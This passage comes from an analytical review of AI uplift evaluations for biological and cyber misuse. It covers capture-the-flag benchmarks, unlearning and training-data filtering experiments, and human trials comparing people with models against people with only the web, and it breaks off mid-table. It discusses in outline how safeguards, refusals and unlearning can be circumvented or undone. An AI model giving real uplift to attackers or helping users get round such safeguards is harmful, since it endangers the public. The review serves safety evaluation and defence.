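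A low score is less reassuring if models can search, because a model with poor recall may be able to look up what it doesn't know. If 30 of the risky models score low for this reason, rather than five, then 43% of the low scorers are risky, and a low score is hardly reassuring. Evaluators who want to rely on low scores should therefore test a model with the same tools its users will have. They will still need to compare the result with what people find when they search for themselves.

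Outside help can let a model solve many more problems. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a model on exercises in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The number it solved rose from 39 to 73 out of 100 when the researchers let it retrieve relevant knowledge and gave it better tools. They made both changes together, so retrieval alone may account for only part of the gain.

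Low scores can have other causes too. Meta found that two models sometimes answered multiple-choice questions in the wrong format, and that another refused 3–4% of the questions on two of Meta's private biology tests. Strict marking, like the virology test's, can also give no credit for knowledge that would help an attacker. The asymmetry holds best when evaluators have ruled out these explanations.

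Li and colleagues give three reasons to care about knowledge even if materials and equipment are the main obstacles. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce those obstacles, some knowledge helps people get round them, and knowledge of more dangerous threats can raise the expected harm even if most attempts fail. These are good reasons to measure knowledge, but a high score is still ambiguous, because an attacker might have found the same information elsewhere.

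### Whether recall predicts practical hacking

Researchers can check the link between knowing and doing in cybersecurity, because they can safely let models attempt practical tasks. Ji and colleagues used solutions from past capture-the-flag competitions to write 1,996 multiple-choice questions, then removed the options to make an open-ended version of each. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.83% with the options to 50.70% without them. Five undergraduate players answered a sample of the questions and averaged 63.33% with options and 32.66% without.

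The answer options also hid differences between models. Llama 3 scored 86.52% on the multiple-choice questions, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's 85.87%. Without the options, Llama 3 scored 36.82% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.90%.

Solving the challenges was harder still. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's practical success rate was 19.5% when it could not retrieve outside knowledge. Ji and colleagues found that models often failed because they lacked the right software or couldn't fix a faulty program, even when they had identified the right method. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop, from about 70% on knowledge tests to 20–40% in exercises where models had to attack and defend at once. Its authors work mainly for a security company, and their results depended heavily on the software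 they used to run each model.

These gaps show that practical tasks are harder than quizzes, but quiz scores could still predict practical performance. Students may average 90% on a theory test and 20% on a practical exam, yet those who do best on one may also do best on the other. Researchers have to compare several models on both quizzes and practical tasks to find out whether recall predicts performance.

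Krishna and colleagues found that the language model Nova Premier did better than Nova Pro on cybersecurity questions but no better on 40 practical challenges. Safety filters may partly explain the result on the challenges, because they stopped Nova Premier before it finished at least one of the attacks it had planned.

Meta compared four open-weight models from 2025. Its practical tests included 40 challenges from a collection called Cybench and ten practice machines from the training platform Hack The Box.

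| Model | WMDP cybersecurity score | Cybench challenges solved, out of 40 | Hack The Box steps completed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% |

The models rank in almost the reverse order on Cybench as on WMDP. The model with the highest knowledge score solved the fewest challenges, and the one with the lowest solved the most. But on Hack The Box, the two models with the higher knowledge scores completed more steps, although none of the four fully broke into any machine. For this test, Meta told the models which weaknesses were present and what steps to take, and gave them the result of any step they failed. Recall may matter more when someone else has done the planning.

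With only four models, either pattern could be due to chance, and some of gpt-oss-120b's failures may have been partial refusals. These comparisons don't establish that recall predicts practical performance, and they are too small to rule it out. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

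## Experiments that take the knowledge out of the model

Researchers can test whether recall matters by removing hazardous knowledge from a model and leaving the rest of it unchanged. This is a cleaner test than comparing two different models, because the one that knows more biology usually also reasons better and explains things more clearly. If recall helps an attacker, the altered model should be less useful to them than the original, but the removal should make little difference if they could easily get the facts elsewhere.

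Researchers have mainly used two methods. Unlearning trains a finished model further so that it loses hazardous knowledge. Data filtering removes hazardous documents from the training text, so the model never learns from them.

### Unlearning

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method together with WMDP in 2024. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read. The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), scrambles the activations for hazardous text and keeps those for ordinary text close to what they were. It adjusts the model to reduce a total error:

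total error = forget error + α × retain error

The forget error measures how far the activations for hazardous text are from a fixed random pattern. The retain error measures how far the activations for ordinary text, here Wikipedia, have moved from their original values. A larger α gives more weight to preserving general knowledge. The hazardous text included research papers behind WMDP's biology questions but not the questions themselves, so the model could not simply learn to get those questions wrong.

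The table shows scores before and after unlearning. Guessing would give 25%. MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, measures general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

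Corrected for guessing, Yi-34B's biology score fell from 67% to 8%. The overall drop in MMLU was small, but Zephyr-7B's scores on that test's virology and computer security questions fell sharply, and doctors and network defenders use that knowledge too. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

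It is also unclear whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only stops the model from expressing them. Li and colleagues trained a simple program to read the answers from the unlearned models' activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. But RMU changes just three of a model's layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that it may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. A model that was never trained on the documents is a better comparison.

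### Filtering the training data

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, so differences in their scores should come from what that text contained.

The filter first flagged every document containing two or more of about 6,000 specialist terms, which a language model had picked out of papers related to WMDP's biology questions. In the main phase of training, the researchers removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the total. The final phase used more scientific and instructional text. The stronger version of the filter again removed all flagged documents, or 9.4% of that phase's total. The weaker version passed them to a classifier, a program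 trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, and removed 5.0% of the total. Every version the researchers tried added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's public biology questions. Clues in the answer options can inflate such scores, so the researchers relied on two harder tests. One was the stricter set of 868 multiple-choice questions. In the other, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the alternatives.

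| Training data | Stricter multiple choice | Answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Stronger filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the models could not compare answers, filtering lowered their scores to about chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that remaining advantage may be skill at taking tests. Further training on documents with deliberately false biology often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspected that exposure to biological vocabulary had helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

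Filtering did little harm to general ability. The stronger filter lowered the average score on four general tests by half a percentage point, and the weaker one raised it by almost two. But both filters removed a lot of harmless biology, and the researchers warned that standard tests might not detect some of the effects.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while its scores on harmless tests showed no significant drop. They describe this as a 33% reduction relative to guessing:

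(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The model's score, corrected for guessing, was about 12% before filtering and 8% afterwards. The drop is well outside the margin of error, but because the starting score was so low, it is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model that could answer most of the questions.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier that does well in testing can make a poor filter. A large language model was the best of their classifiers at recognising harmful documents they had generated for the test. But when they used it to double-check the documents a smaller classifier had flagged, filtering this way slightly raised the harmful score. They thought real training documents might differ too much from the generated ones.

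### Finer filters and larger models

Removing whole documents wastes harmless text, since an article about farming may contain a single sentence about a disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens (words or parts of words). They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

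The largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in more distant subjects. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to learn to predict medical text as well as a model trained with tokens removed, and about one-thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents removed.

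So far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has grown with model size, so larger models do not appear to make up for the missing facts by working them out from the science they still know. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same pattern in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They also developed an alternative to filtering that stores knowledge of subjects such as virology and cybersecurity in separate modules. A provider could switch the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. With a module off, the model performed much like one that had never been trained on documents about that subject.

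*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that confines biology knowledge to a removable part of the model. The method removed more of that knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of general knowledge, even when some documents had the wrong labels. Mislabelled documents are a serious problem for filters, because a model may learn a fact from the few that the filter misses.

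These results support the judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that filtering is an effective defence against some undesired capabilities. But the models were far smaller than leading commercial ones, and the trends with size are based mostly on how well models predict text. A large model that can reason through a problem in many steps might still reconstruct some of what the filter removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the findings apply to models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary language.

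### Reading a fact instead of recalling it

The most important result for the dispute over recall comes from an open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from biology papers related to WMDP. The models being tested answered the questions twice, once from memory and once with the relevant abstract provided.

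According to EleutherAI's account of *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered model scored close to chance when it answered from memory, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when it was given the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to find an answer in a scientific text. A model that can search the web may therefore be able to look up many of the facts it would otherwise have to remember.

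This supports the argument that recalling public facts adds little, but the test was easier than a real search. Each model received the right abstract and no irrelevant or contradictory pages. The researchers had also asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract. In a real search, the model would first have to find the right paper, and the answer might be spread over several papers that disagree. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit on how well search can replace memory.

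The researchers suggest a model that can search for harmful information probably gives limited uplift, because a person could use the same search tool directly. Their experiment showed that a model can manage without stored facts if it has the right text. It didn't test whether a novice could find and understand that text without the model's help.

The researchers also applied circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text much as RMU does. Models with this safeguard often failed to answer even when given the abstract. An evaluator who tested them only from memory would miss this difference from the filtered models, which also did badly from memory.

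### Where removal still makes a difference

Whether removing facts achieves anything depends on how easily search can replace them. Suppose a task requires five facts, and an unfiltered model has a 90% chance of recalling each one. If the chances are independent, it recalls all five 59% of the time. A filtered model has to look them up. If each search succeeds 95% of the time, it finds all five 77% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model recalls them. If each search succeeds only 40% of the time, it finds all five about 1% of the time.

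*Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works on precise scientific knowledge because models learn it from a small share of their training documents. Other researchers had less success filtering out toxic language, which a model can produce without precise knowledge. If the hypothesis is right, filtering should work best on facts that appear in very few places, which are also the facts people are least likely to find by searching.

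The experiments provide little direct evidence about such facts. They mostly used WMDP or related material, which leaves out the most sensitive questions. Even for the 122 questions that Li and colleagues kept private, nobody measured how hard the answers were to find.

Removal also matters more when a model runs offline, because it can then use only what it learned in training and what its user supplies. This mainly concerns open-weight models, whose makers cannot control how people run them. A filtered model running offline cannot fetch a missing paper, so the user has to know that the paper exists and find it some other way. That is little protection if the fact is on the first page of search results, but it could be a real obstacle if only specialists know where to look. *Deep Ignorance* and Rathi and Radford both found that filtering withstands deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge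 much better than unlearning does, but it does not withstand them indefinitely.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can control what the model reads. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that such a company could give a filtered model access to a database of sensitive research only when it is working for trusted users. The model's ability to use supplied text would then be an advantage, because a vaccine researcher could get full answers even though the model had never memorised the material. Restricting access in this way would protect only information that other users could not find through an ordinary web search.

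### Test scores and attackers

These experiments measured how well models answered questions or predicted text, not whether removing the knowledge makes an attacker less likely to succeed. A model that loses 30 points on a knowledge test may become useless to a novice, or the novice may find the missing facts with a few searches.

A trial could measure how much a model's stored hazardous facts help by comparing people who have only the web with people who also have either the filtered or the unfiltered model. Suppose that 30% of the web-only group complete a task, compared with 45% of those with the filtered model and 47% of those with the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model then raises the completion rate by 17 percentage points, but only two of those points come from its stored hazardous facts. The other 15 come from abilities that filtering leaves in place, such as explaining a paper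 or spotting a mistake.

If the group with the filtered model managed only 32%, removing the same facts would eliminate 15 of the 17 points of uplift. A knowledge test would give the same scores in both cases.

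## Trials on paper: people with a model against people with the web

Since 2023, researchers have run trials in which some people get a language model and others have only the web. Participants write an attack plan or a laboratory procedure, or answer hard questions, and the organisers compare the two groups' results. Nobody handles real material. These trials come closer to measuring uplift than a knowledge test does, because people have to get information out of the model and use it.

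### How the trials work

Organisers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about, such as students who have taken a single biology course. They assign them at random to use a model or the web, because people who choose to use a model might already be quicker or keener than those who don't. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them similar in everything but the model. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. When the product is a plan, experts mark it against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, ideally without knowing the writer's group.

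The web-only group must not use AI, and some organisers have enforced this more strictly than others. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had the group search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. They logged every use of the models on their own platform but could not rule out that someone had opened a chatbot elsewhere. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, gave their web-only participants a traditional search engine. The strictest controls were in a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), whose organisers blocked all known AI tools with firewalls on the network and on each device.

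When people in the web-only group secretly use a chatbot, the model looks less helpful than it is. Suppose the true success rates are 10% with the web and 30% with a model. If a quarter of the web-only group do this, that group's success rate rises to 15%, and the measured gain is 15 percentage points instead of 20.

Organisers also decide whether to leave on the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. A trial with safeguards estimates what an ordinary customer could get from the model, while a trial without them estimates what someone could get after defeating them. If a trial with safeguards finds no gain, the model may lack useful knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and refuse to share it.

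### Two early trials with no clear result

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran an early trial for RAND, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the web alone or the web and a language model, and experts judged how workable the plans were. Teams with one of the two models tested produced slightly better plans than teams with the web alone, and teams with the other model produced slightly worse ones. Gupta and colleagues give the p-value as 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

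RAND's teams used public versions of models from the summer of 2023, with safeguards on, and participants reported that refusals hindered them. The plans that novices wrote with a model still had major flaws. The trial is therefore good evidence that those products did not greatly improve anyone's planning, but with only 15 teams it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a larger trial, of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology. OpenAI gave some of each group a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, and graders scored everyone's answers out of ten. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than those without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points.

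These gains in accuracy were not statistically significant, but they could still be real. Suppose 25 experts have the model, 25 do not, and scores within each group typically vary by two points. The groups' average scores would have to differ by about 1.1 points to be significant, so a real gain of 0.88 would usually go undetected.

The experts appeared to gain more than the students, although the usual worry is about novices. Experts can ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer, which Gopal and colleagues had identified as difficult for beginners. The gap may also be due to chance.

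### Anthropic's planning trials

The results changed with newer models. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had only eight to ten people, Anthropic hired them through two contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte did the grading.

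People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the web-only group, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Their plans also had substantially fewer critical failures, meaning mistakes that would ruin the whole effort. In an earlier trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic found that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

The multiplier compares marks and doesn't measure the chance of success. A trainee mechanic whose mark in a written exam rises from 20 to 50 has scored 2.5 times as much, but may be no more able to get an engine running if one of the remaining errors is enough to prevent it. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies, because a real attacker would also need materials, persistence and tacit knowledge. It considers the contrast with the 2023 null result a clearer warning sign, but not proof that novices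 could succeed.

Anthropic then moved on to biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours of working time to write a complete procedure for a demanding virology task that scientists have already published. The rubric listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would guarantee that the procedure did not work. The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gives these averages:

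| Who wrote the procedure | People or runs | Days allowed | Critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | – | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than a web-only group of six. They earned about 64% of the available marks on average, while the web-only group earned 37%. In the earlier trial, biologists with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a web-only group of 11.

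Yet nobody wrote a complete procedure. The best one produced with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, no fewer than the best one produced with Opus 4.6. Every procedure would have failed, so there was no uplift in the trial if uplift means a higher chance of success. But 12 people are too few to rule out such an effect. If each had a 20% chance of writing a working procedure, all 12 would fail about 7% of the time. Fewer errors could also matter outside the trial, where someone could test a procedure, see it fail and ask the model for help again.

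In the table, biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had one day less, and with ten people in each group, a few weak participants could account for the rest of the difference. A difference of one critical failure between groups this small may therefore have little to do with the model.

The biologists do not seem to have added much to what Mythos Preview could do alone. Its five unaided procedures ranked between the middle of the human group and the 83rd percentile. This could be the more worrying result when considering people without a doctorate, since it suggests that they might get most of the benefit by letting the model do the work. Each of the five procedures still contained three to five critical failures.

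In a second exercise, Anthropic gave ten biologists Mythos Preview and 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning its premise. Anthropic compared these results with those of earlier models, not with those of a web-only group. More generally, it measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, so a gain by that standard does not show that a new model offers more help than other current models.

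Anthropic reported further exercises in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. Five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. The teams said the model had helped moderately or a great deal at most stages, and least with acquisition and production. These were their own impressions, and a team cannot know how it would have done without the model. In chemistry, non-experts with Mythos 5 did significantly better than non-experts with only the web, although their plans ran into problems of scale that the model could not solve.

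Anthropic's strongest result came from a peaceful exercise in protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams, which Anthropic took to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Every team used the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

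The teams finished in 16 hours. Expert graders estimated that they would have needed an average of 72.5 working days without AI. If the estimate is even roughly right, the model saved a lot of time. Trials that give both groups the same deadline detect such savings only when the web-only group runs out of time.

### A larger trial with a stricter test

Anthropic's groups were small enough for a few people to change the result. Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and the risk consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial, with 527 participants who had limited scientific training. Those in the biology scenario, for example, had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each participant wrote a plan for a chemical, biological or radiological attack, or for smuggling nuclear material.

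One group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with a pre-release model on the second. Another group used only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. The researchers could therefore test whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. Experts who did not know which plans had used the model scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

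The researchers counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale in both comparisons. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then trained the model to resist the requests that had helped most and updated its filters, after which the model no longer exceeded the researchers' limits.

The lack of material uplift in biology is the best evidence in these trials against the alarm about novices. The comparison of plans written from scratch involved 90 people without the model and 49 with it, far more than in any of Anthropic's trials. But the test could miss gains that matter. The 0.88 points that OpenAI's experts gained would have been too small to count as material uplift, even if statistically significant. For biological plans made with the model, the lowest of experts' average estimates of the chance of releasing a weapon was 7%,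 so even from zero it could not have risen by the ten percentage points needed to qualify. The plans could still have qualified on other measures, such as accuracy.

Experts in the trial also judged whether the model's instruction was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. It reached that level in 69% of cases in chemistry, 68% in the radiological scenario and 19% in biology, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A model can therefore explain a subject at an expert's level without improving a novice's plan much more than a search engine would, which limits what a knowledge test can show.

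### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues found the clearest gains of any of these trials, but mostly on tests with known answers. They used eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, similar tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, and coding tasks such as designing DNA fragments. The time limit was an hour and a half for a typical question and 13 hours for the longest task.

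Ten people without science careers, among them graduates in English, film and sociology, did the written tests. They alternated between using models and using only the web, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without models. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did the coding tasks and the longest virology task, with or without models. Those with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which became available partway through the trial.

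Overall, the odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without a model and just over 17% with one, so a right answer was about 3.4 times as likely with a model.

| Task | Web only | With models | Experts with the web |
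|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| DNA fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Strict marking makes some of these ratios look large. The pathogen test, like the virology test, gives no credit for a partly correct answer. If a question has five statements and a novice judges each correctly 60% of the time, the novice will get the whole question right about 8% of the time. If a model raises the figure for each statement to 75%, the novice will get the whole question right about 24% of the time, so a modest improvement in knowledge triples the score. Strict marking does not explain the whole gain, because people with models also came closer to the right answer when the researchers gave credit for near misses.

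On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with models outscored experts who had only the web. The exception was molecular biology, where the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had at least an hour and a half, so these results don't show that the novices would outscore the experts with equal time.

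Novices with models often did worse than a model alone. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. The novices must sometimes have rejected a correct answer, or asked in a way that produced a worse one. A model's test score can therefore overstate how much it will help a beginner. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, novices with models scored 27.8%, higher than the best model alone, which scored 21.1%.

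It is harder to establish what the models contributed. Participants most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful help, followed by finding information, and only 12% named detecting errors. Yet when Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the participants' written responses, correction of major errors was among the things that increased most with access to models. Participants with models were still unreliable judges of their own work. When completely confident, they scored only about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for equally confident people with the web alone.

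The models in this trial had their usual safeguards. Nearly nine in ten participants with models gave no sign of trouble getting past these, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory problems, which a model has little reason to refuse. When the researchers tested four models alone on the long virology task, two refused most or all of it.

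### Participants who already had the key paper

The long virology task was the only one of the eight on which models made no significant difference, and the only one for which the researchers gave every participant the main scientific paper behind the task. Web-only participants scored 58.2%, compared with 53.4% for those with models. The model users did better on one of the six parts, worse on three and equally well on the first part.

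Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper explains the result, because it turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If so, much of the gain on the other tasks came from helping novices find the right information. Once both groups had it, the models' explanations added nothing that the trial could detect. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* had a similar outcome for models.

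These results support both sides of the argument about free availability. On the long task, people who had the published source did not benefit from a model, which fits 1a3orn's principle of substitution well. But the researchers had given them the source, so they did not have to find it. On the virology and pathogen tests, novices who could search the web for an hour and a half answered only 5% and 10% of the questions correctly, respectively.

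A model can help find the right source. Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on the long task, withholding the paper but allowing web access, and the models consistently found and cited the appropriate literature by searching. Removing stored facts from a model might therefore not remove this kind of help.

The result is suggestive but not conclusive. It comes from a single task with about 15 participants, all with technical backgrounds, while the written tests used people from other fields. The graders also gave marks for partly correct answers on the long task, which raises low scores. The researchers accidentally omitted a required instruction from the last part, so they marked people on only seven of its ten criteria. The omission mainly affects comparisons between people and models, because both groups of people had the same instructions.

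A better trial would use four groups on the same task: web only, web and paper, web and model, and all three. If the web-only group scored 20% and the other three each scored about 55%, the model would be doing little more than finding the paper. If the group with all three scored 80% instead, the model would also be helping people understand or apply the paper.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested models of different ages. RAND and OpenAI tested models from 2023 and found no significant gain. Anthropic found large gains with models from 2025 and 2026, as did Zhang and colleagues. But Gupta and colleagues tested a later model than RAND did and still found no material uplift in biology, so the task and how each study tested for a gain must also have mattered.

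A model can also mislead people on questions that go beyond well-known material. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Those with a model did slightly worse than those without. The difference was not significant, but many of the model users' mistakes came from false statements by the model. People who knew the subject might have noticed these errors, but the participants were unfamiliar with it and had little to check the statements against.

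Refusals can prevent users from getting at what a model knows. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial in which ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and Kimi K3 scored 60%, but Beam refused 64.6% of a set of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. The plans written with Kimi K3 scored 6.6 on average, and those written with Beam scored 0.4. The models' recall almost certainly can't explain that gap, but Beam's more frequent refusals could explain some of it.

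One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of the whole group's marks, which could just as well be luck. Eight of the other nine scored zero, as did nine of the ten people using Beam. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial could not establish this because it had no web-only group. It shows that most novices failed with either model, not whether they would have done better or worse with a search engine. If the main concern is a single capable attacker, the person who scored 56 matters more than the median of zero.

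Grading can also create or hide a gain. A rubric that gives marks for each correct element will show progress long before a plan could work, as in Anthropic's virology trial. If a rubric is so demanding that nearly everyone scores zero, real improvement among beginners won't show in the scores. All the graders had to estimate whether a plan would work without seeing anyone try it, a limit that Gupta and colleagues accept as unavoidable for attack plans.

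The largest gains come from trials that measure the outcome with a knowledge test. If a model alone can answer half the questions, people who are allowed to consult it will score higher. About 80% of the people with models in Zhang and colleagues' trial asked for direct answers to key questions. Their higher scores show that beginners can get useful facts from a model that they fail to find on the web, which a model's own score cannot show. But a knowledge test doesn't distinguish people who copy a correct answer from people who understand it well enough to use it.

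## Trials in real laboratories

Researchers can test whether a plan works in a wet lab, where people handle real biological or chemical material, whereas people who grade a written plan have to estimate. Few researchers have run uplift trials in wet labs, because these trials need a fully equipped laboratory, harmless stand-ins for dangerous work and volunteers with weeks to spare. In the largest such trial, novices with models were no more likely to finish than novices with only the web. A later study of the participants' notebooks greatly weakens the conclusion some readers drew from this result, that novices are held back by a lack of practical skill and not by a lack of information.

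### Ten novices at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and described it in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab and randomly split them into two groups of five. One group could use only the web, and the other could also use OpenAI's o1. Everyone had about three days to get a common laboratory bacterium to produce a harmless protein.

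Three of the five people with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the web. In groups this small, chance alone would give the o1 group a lead at least this large about one time in four. One more person in each group finished on a second attempt, which brings the totals to four and two, although the paper gives the web-only total as three. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the totals don't show what people could have done without that help.

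The researchers' observations are more useful than the totals. In early tests with a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech, its instructions to volunteers often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away with o1, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. A knowledge test would miss both problems, since a model can correctly describe how a type of machine works and still be wrong about what the one on the bench looks like.

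Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal tests of statistical significance make little sense for such trials, because people differ too much and success is hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people get stuck. They also recommend a task that almost nobody can finish with the web alone, since a model can't add much if most people succeed without it. But if the task is so hard that few people finish even with a model, a trial needs very many participants to detect a difference.

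### Eight weeks at the bench

The non-profit Active Site ran into that difficulty in a trial in the summer of 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half had a background in biological subjects. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

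The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the web and 77 to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that normally screen for dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they learned which group they were in.

Participants had five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks, which together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not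 know which participants had access to language models.

These are the success rates, mostly from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

| Task | Web only | With models |
|---|---|---|
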